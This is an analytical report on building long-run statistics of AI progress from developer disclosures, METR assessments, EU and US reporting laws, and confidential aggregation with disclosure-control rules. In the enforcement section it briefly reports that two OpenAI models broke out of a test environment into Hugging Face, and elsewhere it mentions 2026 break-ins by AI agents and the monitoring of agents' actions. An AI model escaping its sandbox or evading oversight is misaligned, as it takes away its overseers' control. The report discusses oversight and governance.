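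Loss will also become harder to interpret as models improve. Some text, such as a random password or an arbitrary name in a program, is impossible to predict, so the loss has a floor above zero. Pachocki lists the unknown height of this floor as a challenge. As the loss approaches the floor, its curve will flatten even if models keep improving, and a reader who doesn't know where the floor is could mistake this for a slowdown.

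Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared test text for all the frontier developers. That would largely solve the problem of comparing companies, provided the third party reported loss per character. But someone would have to run the text through models at a stage when developers never release them. Developers who ran it themselves would see the text and could train on it, while a third party would need access to some of the most valuable files the companies own.

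A series can start without a shared text, though. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that how loss changes across one company's models matters most at first. The same post calls on Google and the other frontier developers to publish their loss values.

### Measures of research inside the company

Loss at least has a standard formula, but the three measures Anthropic proposed in September 2026 describe how a company works, and each needs rules for what to count.

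Only developers can produce some figures, such as the share of AI research and development that AI leads. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of this work at the company in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company based the estimate on its own models' ratings of the work.

That method is easy to repeat, but the company keeps changing the models that do the rating. If a newer Claude model rates the work next year, the share could rise because the new model gives AI more credit. Anthropic could check for this by having the old and new models rate the same month's work. If the old model gave 26 percent and the new one 31, a maintainer would know that five points of any later rise came from the switch. People could also rate a sample of the same work, which would show whether the models share a bias towards crediting AI.

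The share also depends on how the company weights the work. Suppose staff and AI complete 100 pieces of research, and AI leads 26 of them. If those 26 are short jobs that take a tenth of the total working time, AI's share is 26 percent by number of pieces and 10 percent by working time. Either figure is defensible, but a series has to use the same one throughout.

The second measure is oversight, or how well people can watch what AI agents do on Anthropic's systems and step in. It is the hardest of the three to turn into a series, because the number of agents and the kinds of work they do keep changing. If the share of actions watched stays at 95 percent while agents take ten times as many actions, the number that nobody watches also grows tenfold, so a maintainer would want the number of unwatched actions as well as the share.

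The third is how Anthropic divides its computing power between uses. The figures are shares of an undisclosed total, so a share can fall while the amount of computing power it represents grows. If the share used to train new models fell from 40 to 30 percent while total capacity doubled, training would use 50 percent more computing power.

Anthropic expects these measures to shift if companies agree to slow development. The measures would then reflect the agreement's effect as well as the state of the technology, which is useful as long as readers know when the agreement began. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measures.

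OpenAI has reported a different kind of internal figure, the share of tasks lasting two to four hours that its models completed without help. It rose from 23 to 46 percent. Staff chose which tasks to hand to the models, so the rise may partly reflect a change in what they chose.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model completes 60 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of unusual ones, and its ability never changes. If 26 percent of the tasks that staff delegate are routine, the overall success rate is 23 percent. If staff learn what the model is good at and the routine share rises to 72 percent, the overall success rate rises to 46 percent.

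The live success rate can also understate progress, because staff may trust better models with harder work. OpenAI could separate changes in the models from changes in the tasks by running each new model on a fixed set of past tasks and publishing that result beside the live figure. The live figure would still be useful because it describes what the models do in practice.

### What METR could check and what it could publish

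Outside evaluators have already found faults in such figures. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It also criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the results gave little evidence about the level of risk.

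METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. A correct conclusion doesn't prove that the measure behind it is good. If Anthropic had repeated the survey every six months without the review, it would have built a series on a faulty questionnaire. METR recommended a larger sample and finer answer options. Those changes would alter the results, so when Anthropic makes them, it should ask some people both versions of the questions.

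By the autumn METR had much greater access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. It prefers to let evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

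METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could state publicly that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

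METR could still state its main conclusions. Globaia, a website that summarises the assessment, reports that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. An index that used to rise 15 points a year would rise 30 if the factor were 2, about 20 if it were 1.3, and 45 if it were 3.

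METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up in October 2026. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It found that the gains came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

Readers can test these conclusions only against public evidence. METR was able to publish a chart of AECI scores that includes some unreleased models, and dprkay (2026) redrew it in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. One version, with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fitted the points quite well. That pace is slower than METR's central estimate but within its range.

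nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that now covers the METR assessment, offers a different cause. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's showed no speed-up then, but one of about the same size in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't be the same event arriving later, instead of the result of AI helping with research.

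That question is directly relevant to the 80 percent figure, which METR says is a guess. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about what has driven progress since then. Public ECI scores can show when progress sped up, but not whether AI assistance caused it. To judge that, outsiders need the kind of evidence Anthropic redacted.

Access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two.

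METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases may be accurate, but in a series, a change from "less than two" in August to "more than two" in December could represent a move from 1.97 to 2.03 or from 1.2 to 5. A published estimate with an interval would let readers distinguish the two cases.

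The wording also affected a judgement about safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. A statement that nothing was redacted can therefore mean that the evaluators saw little sensitive material. The heavily redacted November assessment probably rests on better evidence, although its readers can check less of it.

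The worst outcome for a long-run measure would be redactions that change from one assessment to the next. If Anthropic allowed METR to publish an estimate in November and blocked it six months later, the series would have a gap unrelated to AI progress. Anthropic and METR could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a few results that METR may always publish, such as the central estimate and its range, while Anthropic keeps its right to redact the evidence behind them.

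A company's view of what is too sensitive to publish can also change quickly. A month after the redacted assessment, Anthropic published its loss curve. OpenAI had just published its own, and Pachocki wrote that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify giving competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Evaluators should therefore keep a list of redacted results and ask for them again later, since old figures can complete a series after they lose their commercial value.

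### A checklist for turning a figure into a series

A developer's figure can be used over many years when the developer, or an outside body working with it, meets five conditions. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures, outsiders can do least on their own about the fourth condition.

1. Fixed definition. The developer publishes the formula, the unit and the rules for what counts. For loss, this means loss per character, the stage of training at which the developer measures it, and the format of the test. For the share of research that AI leads, it means a weighting by pieces of work, hours or cost, and a description of the rater.

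2. Frozen test set. The same text, tasks or past projects stay in use, and the developer keeps them out of training. An outside body can hold a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, without seeing the contents. This proves that the test is the same one, though it can't prove that no model trained on it.

3. Overlap at each change. When the text, tokeniser, questionnaire or rater has to change, the developer measures several models or periods both ways, including old and new ones, and publishes the pairs. A developer can do this for loss only if it has kept its models as they were before reinforcement learning, so it has to decide to keep them years before anyone needs the comparison.

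4. Outside check. People with no stake in the result recalculate the figure from the underlying data and publish any disagreement. For loss, Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training methods and datasets, and also give the model some extra training to bring out abilities that the company may have hidden. Audited records of computing use can support the check. The evaluators' right to disclose redactions should be in the agreement from the start.

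5. Promised frequency. The developer commits to dates, for example once a quarter, and to covering every model above a stated size, including unreleased ones. Without such a promise, a company can publish after a good quarter and stay silent after a bad one, and the curve will look better than the truth. With fixed dates, a missing value is at least visible on the day it was due.

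## Getting regular data from reporting laws

A law can set the reporting dates and definitions that developers have been slow to promise. Several governments now require AI developers to report on their models, usually to protect the public or copyright holders. Lawmakers did not design these reports to produce statistics, so even a good safety law may not yield any usable numbers. For each law, a maintainer should ask who must report, what quantity they must report and how it is defined, who receives the report and how often, and whether anyone publishes or keeps it.

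| Regime | Who reports | Quantity and definition | To whom, and how often | Public, and kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Makers of general-purpose models; most open models are exempt | Parameters, data points, training FLOP and time, energy, test results | The EU's AI Office, on request | Confidential; kept ten years under the code of practice |
| EU training-content summary | Makers of all general-purpose models, including open ones | Amount of text in one of three ranges; main sources | The public, at release and after further training | Public, with links to older versions |
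| EU systemic-risk notice | Makers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | The fact that a model has passed the threshold | The European Commission, within two weeks | The Commission must publish a list of models |
| California SB 53 | Makers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, risk summaries, incidents; no compute figure | The public at each release; a state office within 15 days of an incident | Documents public, incident totals yearly from 2027; redacted passages kept five years |
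| California AB 2013 | Makers of generative AI offered to Californians | Number of data points, which may be a range | The public, at each release or major change | Public; no rule on keeping old versions |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, incidents | The public; the state within 72 hours of an incident | Frameworks public |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers above $500 million revenue | An outside audit of compliance | Yearly from 2028 | Audit summaries public |
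| US executive order, 2023 to January 2025 | Makers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; owners of very large computing clusters | Training plans, safety test results, cluster size | The Commerce Department; quarterly under a draft rule | Nothing public |
| US voluntary framework, June 2026 | Companies that agree | Access to a model, not a figure | The government, up to 30 days before release | Nothing public |
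| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | None | Each company's own board | Nothing public |

### The EU collects exact figures in private and broad ranges in public

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, uses training compute above 10²³ FLOP as one sign of such a model. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties on its developer.

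The EU AI Act requires every provider, meaning a company that puts a model on the market, to keep technical documentation. Under *Annex XI*, reprinted at artificialintelligenceact.eu, this includes the number of parameters and data points, training FLOP, training time and energy use. Providers of models with systemic risk must also include their evaluation results. The list covers most of what leading developers stopped publishing.

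The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, turns the list into a standard form. The form calls for training compute to two significant figures, which is far more precise than any outside estimate. Signatories must keep the completed form for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

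The public sees none of this documentation unless a company publishes it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers hand it over only when the AI Office or a national authority requests it, and officials must keep it confidential. A figure may therefore stay in a company's files for years without any official reading it. But because of the ten-year rule, if the AI Office decided in 2030 to compile a compute series, signatories should still have the forms for models they released in 2025.

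Such a series would also need one definition of compute. Article 53 allows the Commission to set methods for calculating compute and energy use so that the figures are comparable. Until it does, each provider describes its own method, and the figures may not match. So far, the work on energy consists of a study and a consultation, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

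Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives them three ranges for the amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, so it would include both GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, and Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion. Llama 3.1 had already passed 10 trillion in 2024, so the largest models now always fall in the top range, however fast their datasets grow.

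The ranges are broad on purpose. The Commission designed the summary mainly for copyright holders and others with legal rights over the data, and balanced their interests against companies' trade secrets. Copyright holders need the number of tokens much less than they need to know which websites a company scraped, and the form requires the company to list the top 10 percent of those sites by the amount of text taken.

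Some entries are still useful for long-run measures. A provider must give the date it last collected data and name any model on the market that generated synthetic data for training. Each version of the summary links to the ones before it, so an analyst can see what changed. Most AI databases don't allow this. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025, and must explain any gaps. These summaries could fill in some history, although those for older models will probably have more gaps.

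The EU AI Act requires providers to notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. If the list dated each model, it would give a yearly count of very large models that anyone could compare with Epoch AI's projections. The count wouldn't depend only on compute, because the Commission can add models below the threshold and providers can argue that models above it should be exempt.

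### Enforcement in December 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes, restrict a model's sale, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*; 高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

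The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 providers received requests, according to the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). One set of questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models. The other concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had not published a training summary. These summaries are the only public dataset the Act creates, and some were still missing a year after the duty to publish them began.

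Thirty companies are answering official questions under threat of a fine, which is a better response than any voluntary survey of AI developers has had. But the AI Office uses these requests to investigate companies. The questions differ between providers, and the office does not have to repeat them next year. It could use the same power to collect a regular series by asking every provider for the standard form on the same date each year.

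The European Commission may lack the staff to collect regular data under the EU AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism in Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall a model. A recall would protect the public but would not provide data for measuring AI progress.

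Officials have also learned of an incident after the public did. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The Commission couldn't yet enforce the Act, so the next serious incident will be a fairer test of the law.

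### What the American states collect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before releasing such a model, a developer must publish a report giving the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. None of these documents has to state how much compute the developer used, even though compute decides whether the law applies.

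SB 53 sets one regular timetable. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law keeps these summaries out of public records. They are written assessments, so even someone with access would have to turn them into numbers.

California's other law, AB 2013, covers many more systems because it has no compute or revenue threshold. It applies to nearly every generative AI system that Californians can use and that a developer released or substantially changed since 2022. The developer must post a summary of its training data, including the number of data points. That number may be a general range, and the law doesn't define a data point. If one developer counted documents and another counted tokens, a million documents of a thousand tokens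 each would be a million data points for the first and a billion for the second.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 has a similar revenue threshold and also requires independent audits. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that developers must commission the audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries.

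The Illinois audits will have dates, independent authors and public summaries of their results, which is most of what a series needs. But the auditor mainly checks whether a company complies with its own safety framework. Suppose a company changes its framework to require testing a model every six months instead of every three. The auditor could report full compliance before and after the change, even though the company tested half as often. To use the summaries as a series, an analyst would have to record what each year's framework required.

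### The federal series that ended early

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to creating an American compute series. Companies that planned to train a model with significantly more computing power than GPT-4 had to tell the government before they began and then report on their work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*. The order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, so the series would have covered capacity as well as training runs.

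The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed quarterly reporting that September, but it never finalised the rule. President Trump repealed the executive order that required the reports on 20 January 2025, within a year of the first reports falling due, so even a quarterly series that started on time would have had no more than four values. Few if any models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by then, so most reports would have described companies' plans. The department published no totals, so the public has no earlier data to link to a new series, whereas the past values of M3 remained available after the Federal Reserve stopped publishing it.

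An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one. If officials ran the same private tests on every model before release, they could build a consistent series of results that included models the developer later withdrew. But by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether officials are keeping comparable results.

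The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds no data. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to whom the auditor reports. The article mentions no figure that companies must give to the government or the public, and no published audit. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use those meetings to settle on one way of counting compute.

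### One model under every regime

Even together, these rules reveal little about a single model such as Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in 2026. Vladimir Nesov's revised estimate for the Opus 4 models is about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 trillion training tokens. If that is right for Opus 4.8, the model is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and below California's. The table lists what the rules should reveal in that case.

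| Regime | The public | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Nothing | Parameters, training FLOP and time, energy use, evaluation results, if they ask |
| EU training-content summary | More than 10 trillion tokens of text; latest collection date; main websites scraped; models that wrote synthetic data | The same |
| EU systemic-risk notice | The model's place on a list | The notice and its evidence |
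| California SB 53 | Anthropic's general safety framework, but no required report on this model | Summaries of risk from internal use of larger models |
| California AB 2013 | Number of data points, perhaps as a range; whether Anthropic used synthetic data | The same |
| New York and Illinois | A framework from 2027 and an audit summary from 2028, neither specific to this model | Incident reports |
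| US voluntary framework | Nothing | Test results, if officials tested the model |
| White House accord | Nothing | Nothing |

The public answers don't give a compute figure. The first formula for estimating compute needs the number of parameters and tokens, but the answers omit the parameter count and give only a minimum for tokens. AI Office staff could find the compute figure on the form if Anthropic keeps one and they request it.

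Nesov suspects that Anthropic partly distilled Opus 4.8 from Mythos 5, and the EU training summary could settle the question. The form covers synthetic data written for distillation, so an accurate summary should show whether another model supplied some of the training text. Analysts who want to count the teacher's compute would then know which models to link.

The summary may need careful reading, because the Commission's notice lets a company describe only the additional data when it builds a new version on a model already on sale. The first summary might list "more than 10 trillion tokens" and the next "1 billion to 10 trillion", which would look like a drop in training data even though the second model had learned from both sets.

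### Documents that describe but don't count

No reporting law yet produces a regular public series on training compute, dataset size or evaluation results. The EU collects compute figures but doesn't publish them. EU and California rules make some information about dataset size public, but in ranges too wide or units too vague to show growth. Evaluation results either stay confidential or appear in reports where each company chooses its own tests.

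The one official number likely to appear every year is a count of incidents. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that combines the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The legal definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury, so some of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents might not qualify. A yearly total that moved between zero and three would not show a trend. New York will also collect incidents, but adding the two states' totals would count some events twice.

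Analysts can turn written reports into numbers by applying a fixed checklist, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a model. A researcher could use these reports to calculate the yearly share of covered models that outside evaluators had tested. This series would be modest, but the law requires the reports behind it, and anyone could check the coding. It would break if the legislature changed what the reports must contain.

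Comparable evaluation results require a shared test that companies can't see in advance. MINT Lab describes a pilot in which an outside evaluator tested a Google model while keeping its prompts hidden from Google. AVERI, an auditing institute, argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access of this kind. Illinois could build a series of comparable results if auditors ran the same hidden tests every year, but that would go beyond the compliance audit in its law.

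### Thresholds that lose their meaning

The American laws and the EU's stricter rules depend on fixed amounts of compute or revenue. As training methods improve, new models can fall below a fixed compute threshold while matching the ability of older models above it. Suppose a given level of ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP this year, and the compute needed falls sixfold a year. Next year a developer can reach that level with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below California's threshold, and a year later with about 8 × 10²⁴, below the EU's as well. The regulator would hear about the first model with that ability but perhaps not about the many later models that matched it.

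Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models fell below California's threshold, which suggests that reporting laws have begun to miss new models. Anthropic still has duties as a company if it has trained any model above the threshold, but SB 53's requirement to report on each new model would not apply to most of its releases. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The European Commission can itself change the EU's threshold.

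A threshold also distorts averages. If three developers train models with 0.6, 2 and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold covers the larger two, which average 5 × 10²⁵. If each developer doubles its compute the next year, to 1.2, 4 and 16 × 10²⁵, the threshold covers all three models and the average is 7.1 × 10²⁵. The official average has risen by only 41 percent because it now includes the smallest model. An analyst could avoid this by following the largest model or the same developers each year.

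Every change in a reporting threshold creates a break in the data. If the EU raised its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the list of models would shrink. To connect the two series, the Commission could publish the count under both thresholds for a year or two, which would take little extra work as long as providers near the old threshold still had to report.

A different weakness of the revenue thresholds is that they make coverage depend on a company's sales rather than on its models. A young company can train a very capable model before it has $500 million in sales, and a large one can fall below the threshold after a bad year.

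### Do mandatory reports invite minimal answers?

Critics of mandatory reporting can argue that once a law sets a minimum, companies will disclose only that minimum. The EU summary form gives this argument some support. Meta voluntarily published a figure of 15.6 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1, but a company in its position could comply fully with the EU form by ticking "more than 10 trillion". If companies came to treat the form as the normal level of disclosure, the law would have made public data less precise. Companies also face fines for misleading answers but not for leaving out optional detail, so volunteering more carries legal risk.

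Companies, including Meta, were already withholding facts they had once published voluntarily. For a long-run series, limited information about every model is more useful than detailed information that stops after two years. Mandatory reporting also covers the companies least willing to disclose information, whose absence distorts the voluntary figures most.

How much a company has to disclose under a reporting law depends on how specific the question is. A company asked to "describe your approach to risk" can comply while saying almost nothing, but one asked to "state training compute in FLOP, to two significant figures" has to give a specific number. The EU's confidential form already includes the compute question, so the weak public answers are due more to the Commission's choice of ranges than to reporting laws as such.

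Narrower ranges would give most of the benefit of exact figures without revealing them. Outside estimates are ordinarily uncertain by a factor of two either way, a fourfold range. A public form with threefold ranges, such as 3 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be more precise, and the developer filling it in would know the true figure. If training compute grew fivefold a year, a developer's largest model would move up a range about every eight months, often enough for an analyst to see whether growth had slowed.

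## Collecting confidential figures and publishing totals

A form that asks for narrow ranges still ties each figure to a named company. Statistical offices collect exact figures in confidence and publish only totals, so they can publish data on industries whose members would never reveal their own figures. A collector could do the same for AI and publish, for example, the total computing power that the leading developers used for training each year.

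### From company returns to a total

The collector and the companies first have to agree on what each figure includes. If one developer counts the compute used to generate synthetic data and another leaves it out, the total follows neither method. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, proposes seven principles for such definitions. The principles are meant to reduce gaming, keep counting consistent between companies and countries, and avoid discouraging companies from reducing risk. For example, if the compute used for safety tests counted towards a legal threshold, a company could stay under the threshold by testing less.

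Each company then submits its figure, which statisticians call a return. In the United States, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) protects returns that federal agencies collect under a pledge of confidentiality. The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* allows the agency to use them only for statistics. Anyone sworn to protect the data who willfully discloses it faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. An agency can appoint outside researchers and contractors as its agents, under the same duties and penalties, so it could bring in people who understand AI training.

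The definitions in the U.S. Code rule out using a company's return to regulate or prosecute the company, or releasing the return under freedom-of-information law. The EU's system differs mainly in that the AI Office can use a company's compute figure to investigate it, which gives a developer near a threshold a reason to choose the lowest figure it can defend. The CIPSEA pledge removes that reason, but it also stops the agency from passing a suspicious return to a regulator. CIPSEA doesn't oblige companies to answer, so a compulsory survey would need a separate law.

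The collector's staff then check each return against the company's earlier ones and against outside evidence. They would probably have queried Writer's 2024 figures, which gave half the chip-hours implied by the number of chips and days. Checking matters more in AI than in a household survey because there are so few companies. If the largest of five developers accounts for 50 of the 100 units in a total and mistakenly reports 100, the total rises to 150.

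### How chipmakers run a scheme

Companies can also organise a collection themselves. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) compiles chip sales from figures its members submit. Its *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation* explains that members report revenue on a fixed schedule, and those that report on time receive a consolidated report covering more than 150 products in four regions. Members also pay fees to fund the service. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *market data* page describes records going back 40 years.

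WSTS never sees a member's revenue. Outside agents add up the returns within each region and send the regional totals to a worldwide agent, which follows WSTS's instructions to add estimates for companies that don't take part. SEMI, the trade association for makers of chip equipment and materials, runs a similar exchange called the *data collection program*. It draws on over 80 percent of the industry and returns the results to participants, but it doesn't track suppliers' market shares.

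AI developers might welcome a similar report, since each would learn its own share of the total. The scheme would be more fragile, though, because one refusal would leave out a large part of the total. Suppose Google refused to report its computing capacity, and the other four leading developers reported figures that matched Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025. Those four figures would add up to 4.54 million H100-equivalents. The collector would have to estimate Google DeepMind's capacity, for which Epoch AI's interval runs from 1.01 to 2.55 million, so the total could be anywhere from 5.55 to 7.09 million.

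WSTS also restricts its detailed reports to members and licensees. A public measure of AI progress would need an agreement from the start that the headline total is free for anyone to use.

### When a total reveals a company's figure

A published total can reveal one company's figure to a rival. If only two companies contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's exactly. Rules that prevent this are called disclosure control. Many statistical offices require at least three contributors, but that isn't enough if one or two of them account for most of the total.

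SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a handbook on disclosure control, recommends the p-percent rule. Under this rule, a total is unsafe to publish if:

> total − largest return − second-largest return < (p / 100) × largest return

The left side is the combined total for all the companies except the two largest. The rule assumes that the second-largest company is trying to work out the largest one's figure, because it can subtract more from the published total than any other rival can. When it subtracts its own figure, the result is higher than the largest company's figure by the amount on the left side.

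The table applies a 15 percent rule to two invented groups of five companies, A to E.

| | Safe total | Unsafe total |
|---|---|---|
| Returns from A, B, C, D and E | 50, 30, 10, 6, 4 | 60, 35, 3, 1, 1 |
| Published total | 100 | 100 |
| B's highest possible figure for A | 100 − 30 = 70 | 100 − 35 = 65 |
| A's true figure | 50 | 60 |
| B's estimate is too high by | 40% | 8% |

In the safe group, C could work out only that A's figure was at most 90. The unsafe group would pass some simpler tests, because it has five contributors and none of them exceeds 90 percent of the total, a limit that some offices use. In an example from SDCTools, the two largest returns are 50,000 and 49,000 out of 100,000. No company comes near 90 percent, but the second-largest can estimate the largest company's return to within 2 percent.

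The collector must keep the value of *p* secret. If B knew that the collector used 15 percent, it could infer from the publication of the safe total that C, D and E together had at least 15 percent of A's figure. B could then divide 70 by 1.15 and conclude that A had at most 61, an estimate 22 percent too high instead of 40 percent.

Overlapping totals need a further check. In another SDCTools example, an office withholds one subsector's production but publishes the other two, 47,600 and 8,002, along with the total of 56,600. Anyone can subtract to find the missing 998. To prevent this, the office has to withhold either a second subsector or the total.

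### Which AI totals would pass

A published total of the five leading developers' computing capacity would easily pass a confidentiality check. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, and 2.80 million for the other three together. By subtracting its own capacity from the total, Google DeepMind could conclude only that OpenAI had at most 4.5 million, which is 161 percent above the estimate for OpenAI.

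Google could do better by also using outside estimates, but so could anyone without the total. If OpenAI subtracted its own capacity and the low ends of Epoch AI's intervals for Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI from the total, it would get an upper limit of 2.4 million for Google. The top of Epoch AI's published interval for Google is already 2.5 million, so OpenAI would learn almost nothing new from the total.

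Narrower totals are much riskier, and the totals that matter most for measuring the frontier often cover the fewest companies. In a given quarter, perhaps only two developers would finish a training run above some very high threshold, and each could subtract its own figure from the published total to get the other's.

AI developers may also know some of each other's figures, because some rent computing capacity to others. The ordinary p-percent test assumes that each company knows only its own return. If B in the safe group also knew the returns from C and D, it could work out that A's figure was at most 54, only 8 percent above the true figure. A collector therefore needs to know who rents from whom before it applies the test.

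A total that is safe to publish today can also become unsafe later. If two developers pulled far ahead, the group's returns could change from the safe pattern to the unsafe one, and the series would stop just as the industry became more concentrated.

### What each remedy does to the trend

When a total fails the test, the collector can change how or when it publishes the total instead of withholding it. The table shows five remedies applied to the unsafe group, in which A's true figure is 60.

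| Remedy | B's highest possible figure for A | Effect on a long-run trend |
|---|---|---|
| Release the total a year late | 65, but for last year | Level and growth are exact, but the newest year is missing |
| Publish a range, 80 to 120 | 85 | Growth over one year is very uncertain |
| Publish an index, with the first year set at 100 | None, unless B learns the total for some year | Growth is exact, but the level is unknown |
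| Add random noise of up to 10 percent | About 76, if the noisy total is 100 | Growth in one year can be up to 22 percent too high |
| Add five small companies with 10 between them | 75 | Exact for the wider group, but a break unless the new companies supply earlier years |

Of the ways to protect confidential figures, publishing them late does the least damage to a long-run measure. With a one-year delay, someone studying a decade of growth loses only the latest data point. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a rival sees a figure about a fifth the size of the current one. A federal agency couldn't rely on delay alone, because CIPSEA's confidentiality sections make no exception for old figures. Members of an industry scheme could agree to have their old figures published.

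Ranges affect growth estimates less as a series gets longer. If the centres of two ranges of this width differ by a factor of 2.5, the true growth could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.75 times. Over six years, the same uncertainty leaves yearly growth known to within about 7 percent. Ranges can therefore record growth over a decade reasonably well, though they are poorly suited to detecting a sudden acceleration.

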